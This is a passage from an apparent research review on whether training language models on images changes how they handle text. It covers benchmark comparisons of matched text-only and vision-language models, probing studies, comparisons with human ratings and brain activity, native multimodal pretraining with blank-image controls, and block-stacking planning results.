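Yang and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2025 with 30 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Vision-language models showed no clear advantage on their test of 349 sensory word triples. BERT, a text-only model from 2018, had the highest overall score (72.21%). CLIP came close with 71.06% and did best on visual words (75.37%), but it scored only 65.07% on the other senses. The test measures more than sensory knowledge, because spelling also affected the results. For example, models tended to place "unwrinkled" closer to "wrinkled" than to "smooth".

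The researchers also wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining an experience. A thousand concern vision, including colours, folded shapes, rotated symbols and body positions. The rest concern sound, touch, taste and smell, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. These are the percentages for four matched pairs, with the text-only model first:

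| Pair | All questions | Visual | Other senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-1.6 | 38.25 → 41.64 | 32.60 → 35.25 | 52.38 → 57.63 |
| Mistral-7B and LLaVA-1.6 | 42.96 → 45.64 | 31.40 → 35.90 | 71.88 → 70.00 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.36 → 51.00 | 39.85 → 41.70 | 73.13 → 74.25 |
| Qwen2-72B and Qwen2-VL-72B | 62.32 → 63.89 | 52.75 → 54.45 | 86.25 → 87.50 |

The average gain was 2.32 points, which Yang and colleagues describe as no clear advantage. That is small compared with the gap between these models and people, who scored 86%. Still, all four pairs improved on the visual questions, by an average of 2.7 points, about twice the gain on the other senses (1.4). Vision may therefore have helped a little, although the extra training could have produced some or all of the gain.

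As with the word triples, the result depends on which text-only model is used for comparison. The table uses the plain version of Qwen2-7B. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 5.9 points higher than the instruction-trained version on visual questions but 3.6 points lower on the others, so an average over all the senses can hide changes in opposite directions.

Training on the questions themselves had a much larger effect for one model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-Mini on 1,120 of them, without any images, and its score on the remaining 280 rose from 58.21% to 79.29%. Some of this gain may come from learning the question writers' conventions, because the model scored 100% on colour comparisons, where people agreed with the official answers only 66% of the time. On questions about geometry, symbols and the body, it averaged 67%, compared with 91% for people. Similar but lighter fine-tuning barely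 changed the scores of three Qwen2 models.

### Counting shapes from code

In *A failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen distinguish weak from strong multimodality. A weakly multimodal model can answer questions about images but processes plain text exactly as a text-only model would. A strongly multimodal model also forms vision-like representations of what it reads, which makes it better at written problems that are easier to solve with a picture.

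Their test uses the drawing code described earlier, in which each line gives the two ends of one edge of a rectangle or trapezium. In one example, an edge runs from (1.03, 0.00) to (79.01, 1.54), and another runs from there to (77.98, 53.53). Subtracting the coordinates gives the directions (77.98, 1.54) and (−1.03, 51.99). Multiplying the two first numbers together and the two second numbers together, then adding the products, gives almost zero, so the corner is a right angle. A model has to do this for up to eight shapes, and it gets credit only if it counts both the rectangles and the trapeziums correctly.

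The researchers compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen2.5-VL, and Mistral Nemo with its vision-trained counterpart, Pixtral. They tried prompts with and without worked examples, and with and without written reasoning. In every case, the vision-trained model did about as well on the code as its text-only counterpart, and both did far worse on the code than the vision-trained model did on the pictures. Written reasoning helped the largest Qwen model count all the shapes but didn't help it tell rectangles from trapeziums. The main analysis leaves out LLaVA, which was right only 6% of the time even with the pictures.

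They then used two kinds of probe to look for visual structure in the models' hidden states as they read the code:

- Linear probes predicted how many rectangles or trapeziums the code would draw.
- Contrastive probes learned to match the vector for each piece of code with DINOv2's vector for the finished picture, choosing among 256 pictures at a time.

As a control, the researchers trained the same probes on a language model with random parameters. Probes on the trained models did much better, so those models' hidden states contained some information about the shapes. But the vision-trained models generally contained no more of this information than the text-only ones. The contrastive probes showed the same pattern with ordinary photographs and captions, so the result does not depend on the unusual drawings.

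This is good evidence that late fusion did not make these models strongly multimodal. It does not show that the task requires anything like visual imagery, because a text-only model could solve it by doing the geometry accurately.

### Using knowledge of categories

Late fusion may still help with text in other ways. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven matched pairs of models on questions about categories. The researchers turned lists of the objects in photographs into written descriptions and asked yes-or-no questions about them. The questions often replaced an object with a broader category, so if the scene contained a dog, a question might ask whether there were any mammals. The model also had to answer four versions of the question that named something else, such as fruit,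 and got credit only if all five answers were right.

Six of the seven vision-language models, all but LLaVA-1.5, beat their text-only counterparts, although none of them was given a picture during the test. Most scored close to chance when Qin and colleagues removed the descriptions, so the models had not simply memorised the answers.

The improvement did not come from better category knowledge. In most pairs, the two models did about equally well on direct questions such as "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" The two models in each pair also organised their vocabularies in nearly the same way, with correlations of at least 0.95 between their tables of word similarities. Neither model's table matched WordNet, a database that arranges words by category, noticeably better than the other's.

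Qin and colleagues concluded that vision training had improved how the models use this knowledge. They studied the Qwen2.5 pair more closely, comparing the vector for "dog" in a description with the vectors for the right and wrong categories in the questions. Both models were more likely to answer correctly when "dog" was closer to "mammal" than to the alternatives, and in many layers this link was stronger in the vision-language model. Its vectors for whole questions also separated true categories from false ones more cleanly. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations do not show that the differences caused the better answers.

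Qin and colleagues suggest that visual resemblance might help, since horses look like other members of the horse family, while vertebrates look very different from one another. Resemblance predicted accuracy with a coefficient of 0.52 (standard error 0.19) for the vision-language model and 0.23 (standard error 0.17) for the text-only model. They take this as a sign that resemblance matters particularly for the vision-language model. But the difference between the coefficients, 0.29, is only slightly larger than its own standard error of roughly 0.25, so the data do not establish that the effect of resemblance differs between the two models.

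The gains may also come from practice, since vision-language models typically train on many questions about scenes, like those in the test. Three of the vision-language models had trained on the dataset from which Qin and colleagues built their test. However, the clearest gains came from Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo, which had not, so familiarity with that dataset cannot fully explain the results. Practice with similar questions could still have helped, and Molmo had also been trained to follow instructions, unlike its text-only counterpart. Training a version on the same text with blank images, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment, would show how much the images contributed.

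*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence that visual training affects text. The researchers averaged a model's vectors for text and for images and took the direction from one average to the other:

v = (μ_text − μ_visual) / ‖μ_text − μ_visual‖

They then removed this direction, v, from the hidden states while the model worked on text alone, replacing each hidden state h with h − (h · v)v. They report that the direction had a causal effect on performance in nine model configurations. This shows that something along the direction matters for text, but it may not be visual knowledge. The direction is defined as what distinguishes text from images, so removing it might instead disturb the signals that mark the input as text.

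### Reinforcement learning on images

The gains in Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) came from a later stage of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn a reward more likely. The team, at the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, rewarded the model for correct answers on visual tasks such as counting objects, reading charts and solving science problems that depend on a picture. Its scores on three text-only tests then rose:

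| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 56.7 | 58.9 |

The team suggests that training on visual tasks made the model more certain when counting or extracting structured information. Reinforcement learning on written problems might have had the same effect, and the report does not compare the model with one trained that way. The result therefore shows that visual training need not harm performance on text, but it does not establish that the images caused the improvement.

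Kimi K2.5 also differs from an ordinary late-fusion model. It started from Kimi K2, which had trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and then trained on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images together. In a separate experiment, the Kimi Team kept the total amounts of text and image data fixed and changed when the images were introduced. Models scored 45.5 on text knowledge when images made up 10% of the data from the start, and 43.1 when images were introduced after 80% of training and made up half of the remaining data. The difference in text reasoning was smaller, at 58.5 against 57.8. Adding images late and in high proportion seems worse for text than mixing them in early, but the experiment had no text-only model for comparison, so it cannot show whether images help text performance at all.

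### Changing what training rewards

If ordinary late fusion leaves text alone because its loss does not reward visual representations of text, a different loss might work better. In *A failure of Imagination*, the researchers tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One copy, the teacher, received a picture of the shapes, while the other, the student, received only the code that draws it. Training changed the student so that its hidden states came to resemble the teacher's. For each picture and its code, the loss is

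D = (1 / nd) Σ ‖sₗ − tₗ‖²

where sₗ and tₗ are the student's and teacher's hidden states at layer l, taken at the marker that opens the model's reply and scaled to length 1. The sum runs over all n layers, and d is the number of values in each state. A layer adds nothing if the two states point in the same direction, and 2/nd if they are at right angles. The method is called self-distillation because the model learns from a copy of itself.

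Neither copy received a question or the correct counts during this training. The student had to derive from the coordinates whatever information the teacher extracted from the picture. Afterwards, the student usually counted shapes from code better than both the text-only model and the original vision-language model. It had trained on scenes with at most four shapes, but it also improved on scenes with up to eight. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples.

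The method slightly lowered scores on MMLU, from 72.49% for the original model to 70.14% for the student, and on a set of commonsense tests, from 60.33% to 59.10%. The paper describes this as little or no degradation, but the drop on MMLU is about as large as the average gain from vision on Yang and colleagues' questions.

The experiment shows that the original models had not already learned all the visual structure they could. It is less clear whether the student learned to visualise. Unlike the other models, it had been trained on exactly the kind of code used in the test. The teacher's states also contained information about the number of shapes. The student might therefore have learned to calculate that number without forming anything like a picture, and a teacher given a plain description of the shapes might have worked just as well.

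Gan and colleagues tried a more general version of this idea. They trained language models on ordinary text while also rewarding them for treating captions as similar when a frozen vision model treated the matching images as similar:

L = L_text + λ(1 − S)

Here S is the alignment between the two models, from 0 to 1, and λ sets its weight. The finished language model takes only text. When the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch and measured alignment with CKA, its average score on six text tests rose by 1.20 points. They also fine-tuned seven larger models and tested each on six tasks. With CKA, 37 of the 42 scores improved, but the average change was only about half a point. The paper highlights the best of three alignment measures for each test, which makes the gains look larger.

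In four of the seven models, the largest gain with CKA was on school mathematics, which has little to do with how things look. The alignment term may therefore have improved training in some general way without adding visual knowledge. The models also learned to predict the captions. The paper describes its baseline only as ordinary training without the alignment term, so the extra text could account for some of the improvement.

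Ordinary late fusion trains a model to read images and leaves its knowledge of words largely unchanged, though it may help the model apply that knowledge. Self-distillation, which applies a loss directly to the model's representations of text, can do more, but so far it has clearly succeeded on only one artificial task.

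## Comparing models with human concepts and brain activity

Visual training could make a model's concepts more like people's without raising its scores on questions that have right answers. To look for such a change, researchers compare models with people's judgements about words, their brain activity, and their eye movements during reading.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest method is to ask a model to rate words and correlate its ratings with human averages. For example, the model might rate how strongly people experience a flower through smell. Spearman's correlation, ρ, compares how the two sets of ratings rank the words. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

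Ratings of one property at a time can miss how properties combine. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, give the example of pasta and roses, which both have a strong smell, although pasta is more like noodles. Representational similarity analysis therefore compares the distances between words. In this invented example, each distance combines ratings for smell and taste:

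| Pair of words | Distance for a person | Distance for a model |
|---|---|---|
| pasta, noodles | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| pasta, roses | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| noodles, roses | 5.8 | 2.0 |

For n pairs of words, where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Pasta and noodles are the closest pair for both the person and the model, but the other two pairs are in opposite orders, so ρ is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. Researchers can calculate such distances from hidden states or brain scans as well as from ratings.

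They can also predict brain activity directly. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of neurons. A regression finds weights w that turn the model's activations hᵢ for each word or sentence into the response yᵢ at one point in the brain, by minimising

Σ (yᵢ − w · hᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

The second term keeps the weights small. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses to text that was not used to fit the regression. Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, prefer to compare distances, because fitting a regression makes it hard to tell how much of the match comes from the model and how much from the fitting.

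### Ratings of senses and movements

Xu and colleagues compared human and model ratings for about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from the Lancaster and Glasgow norms. The Lancaster norms cover six senses and five kinds of movement. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated properties that aren't tied to a particular sense or body part. The team used seven of these properties, including how pleasant, exciting, concrete or easy to imagine a word's meaning is.

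For each property, they asked whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. The table counts the properties on which they found no reliable shortfall:

| Model | Training data | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
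| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the models matched people in 16 of 28 cases for non-sensorimotor properties, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement.

The decline was less even when measured by the distances between words. For the two OpenAI models, the correlation with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for non-sensorimotor properties, but 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was between 0.22 and 0.24 lower for both the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom describe movements in words, or that knowledge of movement depends more on having a body. People may also agree less with one another about movement. Measured against human agreement, GPT-3.5 fell short by an average of 1.85 standard deviations for the senses and 1.08 for movement, and PaLM and Gemini also fell further short on the senses. The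 evidence that these models did worse on sensorimotor properties is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did worst on movement.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 and Gemini had improved most on properties related to vision. They correlated human ratings of each of 18 properties with ratings of how easy a word is to imagine. The correlation was 0.69 for visual strength and 0.01 for taste. These correlations explained 70% of the variation in how much better GPT-4 matched people than GPT-3.5 did, and 26% for Gemini compared with PaLM.

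Neither comparison uses a matched pair, and GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than training on images. GPT-4's shortfall on taste was 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 2.79 for GPT-3.5, and training on images is unlikely to have added much to its knowledge of taste. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. General improvements in the models probably explain much of the gain.

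### Knowing what people would say

A model might give human-like ratings because it has learned what people say about their experiences, not because its concepts resemble theirs. Xu and colleagues' procedure makes this objection hard to dismiss. They first asked how strongly the models experienced each word, got replies that the models had no body, and then asked how strongly "human beings" experience it. They argue that the answers still reflect the models' internal representations. That is true, but those could be representations of facts about people. Someone blind from birth could similarly rate "crimson" as strongly visual from what others say about it.

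Models can also learn to match human ratings more closely without any perception. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which fine-tuning on some of the Lancaster ratings substantially improved models' performance. A close match is therefore weak evidence that a model has anything like human sensory concepts.

Poor ratings are more informative. If GPT-3.5 could not identify which words people associate with smell, its training on text had not taught it even this fact about people, or at least not in a usable form.

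*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests comparing the concepts of grounded and ungrounded models. If they do not differ measurably, there is little reason to claim that grounding matters. If they do differ, the two kinds of model cannot be equally good models of the mind, and human data should eventually show which is better. The most useful human data for this do not depend on asking a model what people would say.

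### Listing what comes to mind

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. People had done the same task in an earlier study. Another model sorted the answers into sensorimotor experience, internal states and emotions, social content, and verbal associations, and checks by human coders gave nearly the same results.

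The models produced too many verbal associations and too few internal states. The researchers calculated how often each word led to each kind of answer, then correlated the models' frequencies with those of people. The best model's correlation was 0.37, compared with an estimated correlation of about 0.97 between two groups of people. The people answered in German and the models in English, but translation cannot explain the whole gap, because a second experiment based on a different human study gave similar figures (0.33 and 0.91). Larger models did not reliably do better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

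The same models did much better at rating 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best reached an average correlation of 0.76, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models scored higher. The models apparently encode much of what people associate with these words but do not produce it in the same way when they answer freely.

Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on two versions of Gemma 3 to see whether the models' activations contain this information. A sparse autoencoder is a network that expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, many of which respond to recognisable topics. The researchers wrote sentences that ended in one of 426 nouns, removed the noun, and recorded which features were active when the model was about to supply it. They then checked whether those features tracked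 human ratings of the 751 nouns when the prompt asked for properties. For most dimensions, the best feature's correlation with the ratings was between 0.6 and 0.8.

In the smaller Gemma model, artificially raising a feature's activity made the matching kind of answer more common, by 14.7% for social content and 9.4% for internal states, so the features can affect what the model writes. But some features also respond to unrelated words, and forcing a feature to be active does not show that the model normally relies on it.

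Chlapanis and colleagues doubt that more training on text will close the gap. Training on images does not seem to have closed it either, since the study included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which all accept images. This is not surprising, because a photograph shows little about what someone feels. A simpler cause may also be that training a model to be a helpful assistant makes it more likely to answer with definitions than with feelings, whatever its concepts are like.

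### Concrete words and misleading pictures

If images improve a model's concepts, they should help most with concrete words. Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026), in *Grounded Concreteness*, report this pattern after comparing two Llama 3.1 models with the Llama 3.2 Vision models that Meta built from them. On seven sets of text-only questions, the smaller vision model scored 77.5% and its text-only counterpart scored 68.0%. The larger vision model scored 85.5% and its counterpart scored 78.8%. The gap was wider for questions with more concrete wording. The larger vision model's concreteness ratings were also slightly closer to human ones.

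Vision probably does not explain these gains. When Meta released Llama 3.2, it said it had deliberately left the language model's parameters unchanged while adding vision, so the model's answers to text-only prompts should not have changed. A gain of nearly ten points more likely comes from some other difference in the comparison, such as whether both versions had been trained to follow instructions.

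The evidence from the models' internal vectors is also weaker than the paper suggests. Roy and colleagues grouped words by concreteness and measured how widely each group was spread in a two-dimensional map of the vectors. They describe the vision models' groups as tighter, especially for the most concrete words. In the smaller pair of models, however, the spread fell slightly more for the most abstract words (from 0.87 to 0.75) than for the most concrete (from 0.76 to 0.66).

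Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, asked models to rate about 2,100 words for concreteness and for how easily they bring an image to mind. Without a picture, the text-only Qwen2.5 came closer to human ratings than the vision model Qwen2.5-VL. Its typical error was 0.75 versus 0.98 on the five-point concreteness scale, and 1.28 versus 1.39 on the seven-point imagery scale.

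The researchers then showed the vision models a photograph retrieved for each word. These are the typical errors for Qwen2.5-VL, where lower is better:

| Words | No picture | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract (concreteness) | 0.77 | 1.07 |
| Concrete (concreteness) | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Hard to picture (imagery) | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| Easy to picture (imagery) | 1.11 | 1.01 |

Photographs tended to raise concreteness ratings, which improved the match with human ratings for concrete words and worsened it for abstract ones. For example, people rate "nature" at 2.92, while Qwen2.5-VL gave it 3 with a blank white image and 5 with a photograph. The model seems to have treated the picture as evidence about the word, although the question was about the word in general.

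Fifty people rated 500 of the words for imagery under similar conditions. Photographs raised their ratings too, but did not lower their accuracy as much as the models'. Telling the models that the image might be irrelevant reduced some of their errors, mostly for words that are abstract or hard to picture. A model with visual information therefore also needs to judge when that information is relevant.

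### Brain responses to words

Comparing models with brain scans avoids the problem of asking a model about people, but the results depend on how the people in the scanner encountered the words. In *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, Bavaresco and Fernández (2025) used scans of 36 people who saw 320 nouns one at a time and rated how often they encountered each thing in daily life. Bavaresco and Fernández compared the distances between nouns in these brain responses with those in models' hidden states and in human ratings on 48 dimensions of experience, such as vision, hand action and unpleasantness.

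Text-only models matched people better on both measures. BERT had a correlation of 0.53 with the experiential ratings and 0.23 with the brain responses. Its vision-trained counterpart, VisualBERT, scored lower on both. The fairest comparison is between two other models built on BERT and trained further on the same million Wikipedia sentences. One of them also trained on 83,000 captioned photographs, and it matched both the experiential ratings (0.45 against 0.52) and the brain responses less well. The text-only advantage was smaller for concrete words but remained. Bavaresco and Fernández suggest that the 48 dimensions may be too general to capture what images add, but this would not explain the result for the brain responses. The captions could also have harmed the model, as they seem to have done in other experiments.

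Bavaresco and colleagues obtained a different result when people read words in sentences. Sixteen people saw 180 words, each in six sentences, and thought about what each word meant. VisualBERT matched activity in the brain's language network better than BERT did. But LLaVA and IDEFICS2, which use the late-fusion design of more recent models, did not differ reliably from the language models inside them. All the correlations in this network were low, and the highest was VisualBERT's, at 0.10.

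The sentences may have encouraged people to imagine the things described, which would give a visually trained model more to match. This explanation is uncertain because the two studies also used different words and brain regions. In a second condition, where people saw each word with pictures, every vision-language model did better than its text-only counterpart, but only the vision-language models had received the pictures. When the researchers withheld the pictures from these models, IDEFICS2 still did better than its counterpart, while LLaVA did worse than its text-only counterpart in the visual network.

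### Reading whole sentences

In *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three pairs of models with 52 people who read 148 sentences from science articles in a brain scanner that also tracked their eyes. Readers often look back at an earlier word, perhaps to resolve an ambiguity or connect two ideas. Language models have a loosely similar mechanism called attention, a set of weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes to the current word's vector. The researchers used these weights in a regression to predict how often readers looked back from one word to another, and how the brain responded about five seconds later. They tested each prediction on an article that they had not used to fit the regression.

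Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL predicted the backward eye movements slightly but reliably better than their text-only counterparts, even though none of the models received an image. Idefics2 did not differ reliably from its text-only counterpart, Mistral. Its developers had adjusted the language model only lightly when they added vision, and of the three vision-language models, its hidden states stayed closest to those of its text-only counterpart.

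Visual training made practically no difference to predictions of brain activity averaged over the whole cortex. The differences in correlation between the models in each pair ranged from −0.0006 to +0.0014, well within the 0.01 limit the researchers had chosen for practical equivalence. An average over all sentences could hide an effect on those that describe visible things, so the team also scored each sentence by the average Lancaster vision rating of its main words. In the Qwen2 and DeepSeek pairs, the vision-language model's relative performance improved as the sentences became more visual, but this accounted for only 2.0% and 2.8% of the variation between sentences. A smaller Qwen2 pair showed the same advantage for eye movements but no reliable effect of visual content on the brain predictions.

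A grounded theory would predict the link with visual content, and this result did not depend on asking the models about human experience. The advantage for eye movements is harder to interpret, because better handling of language in general could also produce it. The vision-language models had trained on 225 billion to 1.4 trillion more tokens than their counterparts, including additional text.

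## Training on images and text from the start

A native multimodal model is trained on images as well as text from the start, so the images can influence how its concepts form. Native training also allows cleaner comparisons than late fusion, because researchers who train every model from scratch can decide exactly what data each one receives.

The most careful evidence comes from two 2026 studies by Wu and colleagues at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The July study added image-text material to a fixed amount of plain text, and the October study replaced the images with blanks.

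### Pictures as context

A training example might be a photograph followed by a caption of 12 tokens. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, a photograph of 320 by 320 pixels becomes 100 vectors. The model reads these vectors and the caption as one sequence of 112 positions, but it is trained to predict only the text, so only 12 positions count towards the loss. The patches affect training only by making the text after them easier or harder to predict. Other native models also learn to predict the images.

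As in late fusion, this loss does not directly reward the model for using visual knowledge when there is no picture. But if the model develops a method early in training for relating objects in a photograph, it could also use that method when it reads a written description.

The models in both studies are mixtures of experts. Nearly every layer contains 128 small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. Researchers therefore describe the size of such a model by its number of active parameters, meaning those that process any one token.

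### Adding pictures to a fixed amount of text

In July, Wu and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. Every model received 250 billion tokens of text from web pages, books, academic papers and other sources, and some also received 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens of image-text material, including image patches. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* measures the loss on plain text separately from the loss on image-text examples, unlike the earlier study *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025). A combined loss could hide worse performance on one if performance on the other improved.

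Training on image-text material hardly changed average scores on 16 text-only tests. At the largest size, the model trained without images scored 44.77%, and the models trained with 25, 50 and 75 billion tokens of image-text material scored 45.50%, 45.21% and 46.03%. At each of the other five sizes, the model with the most image-text material scored within 0.7 points of the text-only model.

The image-text material still has a cost in compute, which is roughly

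C = 6ND

where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Wu and colleagues fitted curves relating compute to plain-text loss, then estimated how much total compute each mixture needs to match text-only training. The three mixtures needed 4.7%, 9.8% and 16.9% more.

To illustrate the last figure, suppose that text-only training takes 100 units of compute. With the largest share of image-text material, a model reaches the same plain-text loss after about 117 units, of which 90 go to plain text and 27 to image-text material. The 27 units therefore replace about 10 units of plain text. The image-text material taught the models something about ordinary language, but less than the same amount of ordinary text would have. These estimates assume that developers can also adjust the model's size, so they may not hold for a model of fixed size.

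The clearest improvement was on two kinds of written puzzle. Both come from a benchmark that *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2024) introduced to compare text with images. In the maze puzzles, typed characters mark the walls, the start, the exit and the path between them, and a question might ask how many turns the path takes. The map puzzles give relations such as "Brews Brothers Pub is to the Southeast of Whale's Watches" and ask about the direction from one place to another, or how many places lie in a given direction. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

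| Active parameters | Text only | With 75 billion image-text tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 28.24% | 27.94% | −0.30 |
| 128 million | 27.89% | 30.17% | +2.28 |
| 340 million | 26.40% | 32.39% | +5.99 |
| 590 million | 29.87% | 38.93% | +9.06 |
| 874 million | 32.65% | 33.07% | +0.42 |
| 3 billion | 35.95% | 41.43% | +5.48 |

The advantage does not grow steadily with model size in the table, although Wu and colleagues describe it as growing. The largest text-only model scored 40.28% after 225 billion tokens but fell to 35.95% by the end of training. That 4.33-point drop is nearly as large as the final difference between the two 3-billion-parameter models.

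A model could also get better at solving mazes typed as characters without getting better at reasoning about space. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved mazes accurately only when the prompt listed which squares were connected, which suggests that they relied on methods suited to that format.

Even if the improvement is real, the July study can't show that pictures caused it, because the models trained on image-text material also received extra text and up to 30% more training.

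### Replacing the pictures with blanks

In October, Wu and colleagues removed this confound with the control described earlier, in which both models in a pair train on the same text but one receives a fixed blank vector in place of every image patch. Each model trained on 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion tokens of image-text material, and paired models had the same architecture and training settings.

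To measure what the pictures contribute to prediction, Wu and colleagues defined the anchor gap:

Δ = (L_blank − L_image) / L_image

Here L_blank and L_image are the losses of the two models on the same kind of text. If the model with pictures has a loss of 2.00 on captions and the model with blanks has a loss of 2.12, the gap is 0.12/2.00, or 6%. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 7.4 and 8.3, which are the numbers of equally likely tokens that would give the same losses.

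On plain text, the gap ranged from −0.095% to +0.128% and averaged −0.006%, so removing the content of the pictures had practically no effect on how well the models predicted ordinary language. This helps to explain the July result, in which the image-text material replaced 10 units of plain text, probably because of its words rather than its pictures.

On image-text examples, pictures lowered the loss at every compute budget, and their relative benefit grew with compute:

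Δ ∝ C^0.256

C counts only the compute spent on image-text material. Increasing C tenfold multiplies the gap by about 1.8. Wu and colleagues measured the gap over about a 24-fold increase in compute, and it rose from 3.35% to 8.09% for the model sizes that gave the lowest loss.

This growth does not show that visual knowledge transfers to language, because the model sees the picture when it predicts the caption. A small model makes many mistakes about grammar and common phrases, which a picture does little to correct. The growth may occur because, as a model masters grammar and common phrases, more of its remaining uncertainty concerns things that only the picture shows, such as whether the ball is red or blue.

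General language ability also barely changed. On the fifteen text tests that appear in both studies, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with no image-text material averaged 45.36%, the one with blanks 45.75% and the one with pictures 46.33%.

Results on written spatial problems were different. The largest model trained with pictures averaged 44.25% across 15 text-only tests, against 39.87% for its counterpart trained without them. Captions and extra training cannot explain the gap, because both models had the same captions and the same amount of training.

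However, the October study is not an independent replication of the July one, because the two apparently share image-trained models. The October models' scores match those of July's models with 75 billion image-text tokens on test after test, apart from rounding. If the shared 3-billion model happened to turn out well, it would produce good results in both studies.

### Which spatial tasks improved

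Wu and colleagues divided the spatial tests into six groups and weighted the groups equally. The table shows the final scores of the 3-billion-parameter models. Its last column gives the advantage of pictures, averaged across 13 checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved during training.

| Task group | Blanks | Pictures | Final difference | Average over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between positions | 41.2% | 44.0% | +2.8 | +0.2 |
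| Locating and counting objects | 33.5% | 40.0% | +6.5 | +2.9 |
| Navigation | 42.0% | 44.6% | +2.6 | +3.0 |
| Geometry | 44.0% | 48.1% | +4.1 | +0.6 |
| Everyday physical problems | 57.5% | 61.2% | +3.7 | −0.3 |
| Planning with blocks | 21.0% | 27.6% | +6.6 | +5.2 |

Training with pictures gave better results on all six groups of tasks by the end, but its advantage was consistent during training on only three. Tasks in these three groups require a model to keep track of where things are or to update their positions. For example, a navigation problem might list a series of moves and ask which object the traveller reaches. Wu and colleagues suggest that the other groups depend more on stated relations, geometric rules or knowledge that people often write down.

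The everyday physical problems ask which of two methods would achieve a practical goal, and the right answer may depend on an object's material or on what supports it. On these problems, the model trained with pictures did slightly worse on average than the one trained without them, although both improved greatly with size. This result fits poorly with a simple version of grounded cognition, which might predict that photographs would help most with such familiar objects. Photographs may not show enough about weight or movement, or people may already describe these practical facts in writing.

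The final average lead of 4.38 points is also larger than the average over all 13 checkpoints, which was 1.9 points. The model with blanks was slightly ahead at three of them. Both models improved sharply in the last 25 billion tokens. For instance, the model with pictures rose from 42% to 71% on a test of identifying shapes from coordinates.

Correct answers don't always come from correct spatial reasoning. Wu and colleagues checked the written explanations behind 27 accepted answers from models of every size. They judged 13 consistent and found serious errors in nine. In one problem about moving between objects, the largest model with pictures replaced a downward move with a move to the right and misplaced several objects, but still named the correct destination.

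### Building a tower of blocks

Planning with blocks avoids that problem, because software can check every action in the answer. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned Blocksworld, a classic planning exercise, into a test for language models. The model can pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, or unstack it. It can hold only one block at a time and cannot pick up a block that has another on top.

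Suppose that blocks A, B and C are on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Starting with "A on B" seems natural, and it is legal. But A then covers B, so the model cannot pick up B and place it on C without first removing A. A plan that works builds from the bottom:

1. Pick up B.
2. Stack B on C.
3. Pick up A.
4. Stack A on B.

In the version that Wu and colleagues used, the blocks start separately on the table, so a tower of n blocks takes at least 2(n − 1) actions. The model succeeds only if every action is legal and the finished tower matches the goal. Each model answered 491 problems four times, for a total of 1,964 responses. These are the results for the 3-billion models:

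| Outcome | Blanks | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the tower | 413 | 542 |
| Legal actions, but goal not reached | 1,121 | 523 |
| Illegal action | 427 | 882 |
| Cut off or impossible to interpret | 3 | 17 |

The success rate was 21.0% with blanks and 27.6% with pictures. On problems with five to twelve blocks, the rates were 12.99% and 16.62%. The difference was larger on problems with three or four blocks, where the totals imply rates of 50.2% and 67.5%. More than half of the additional successes therefore came from short plans.

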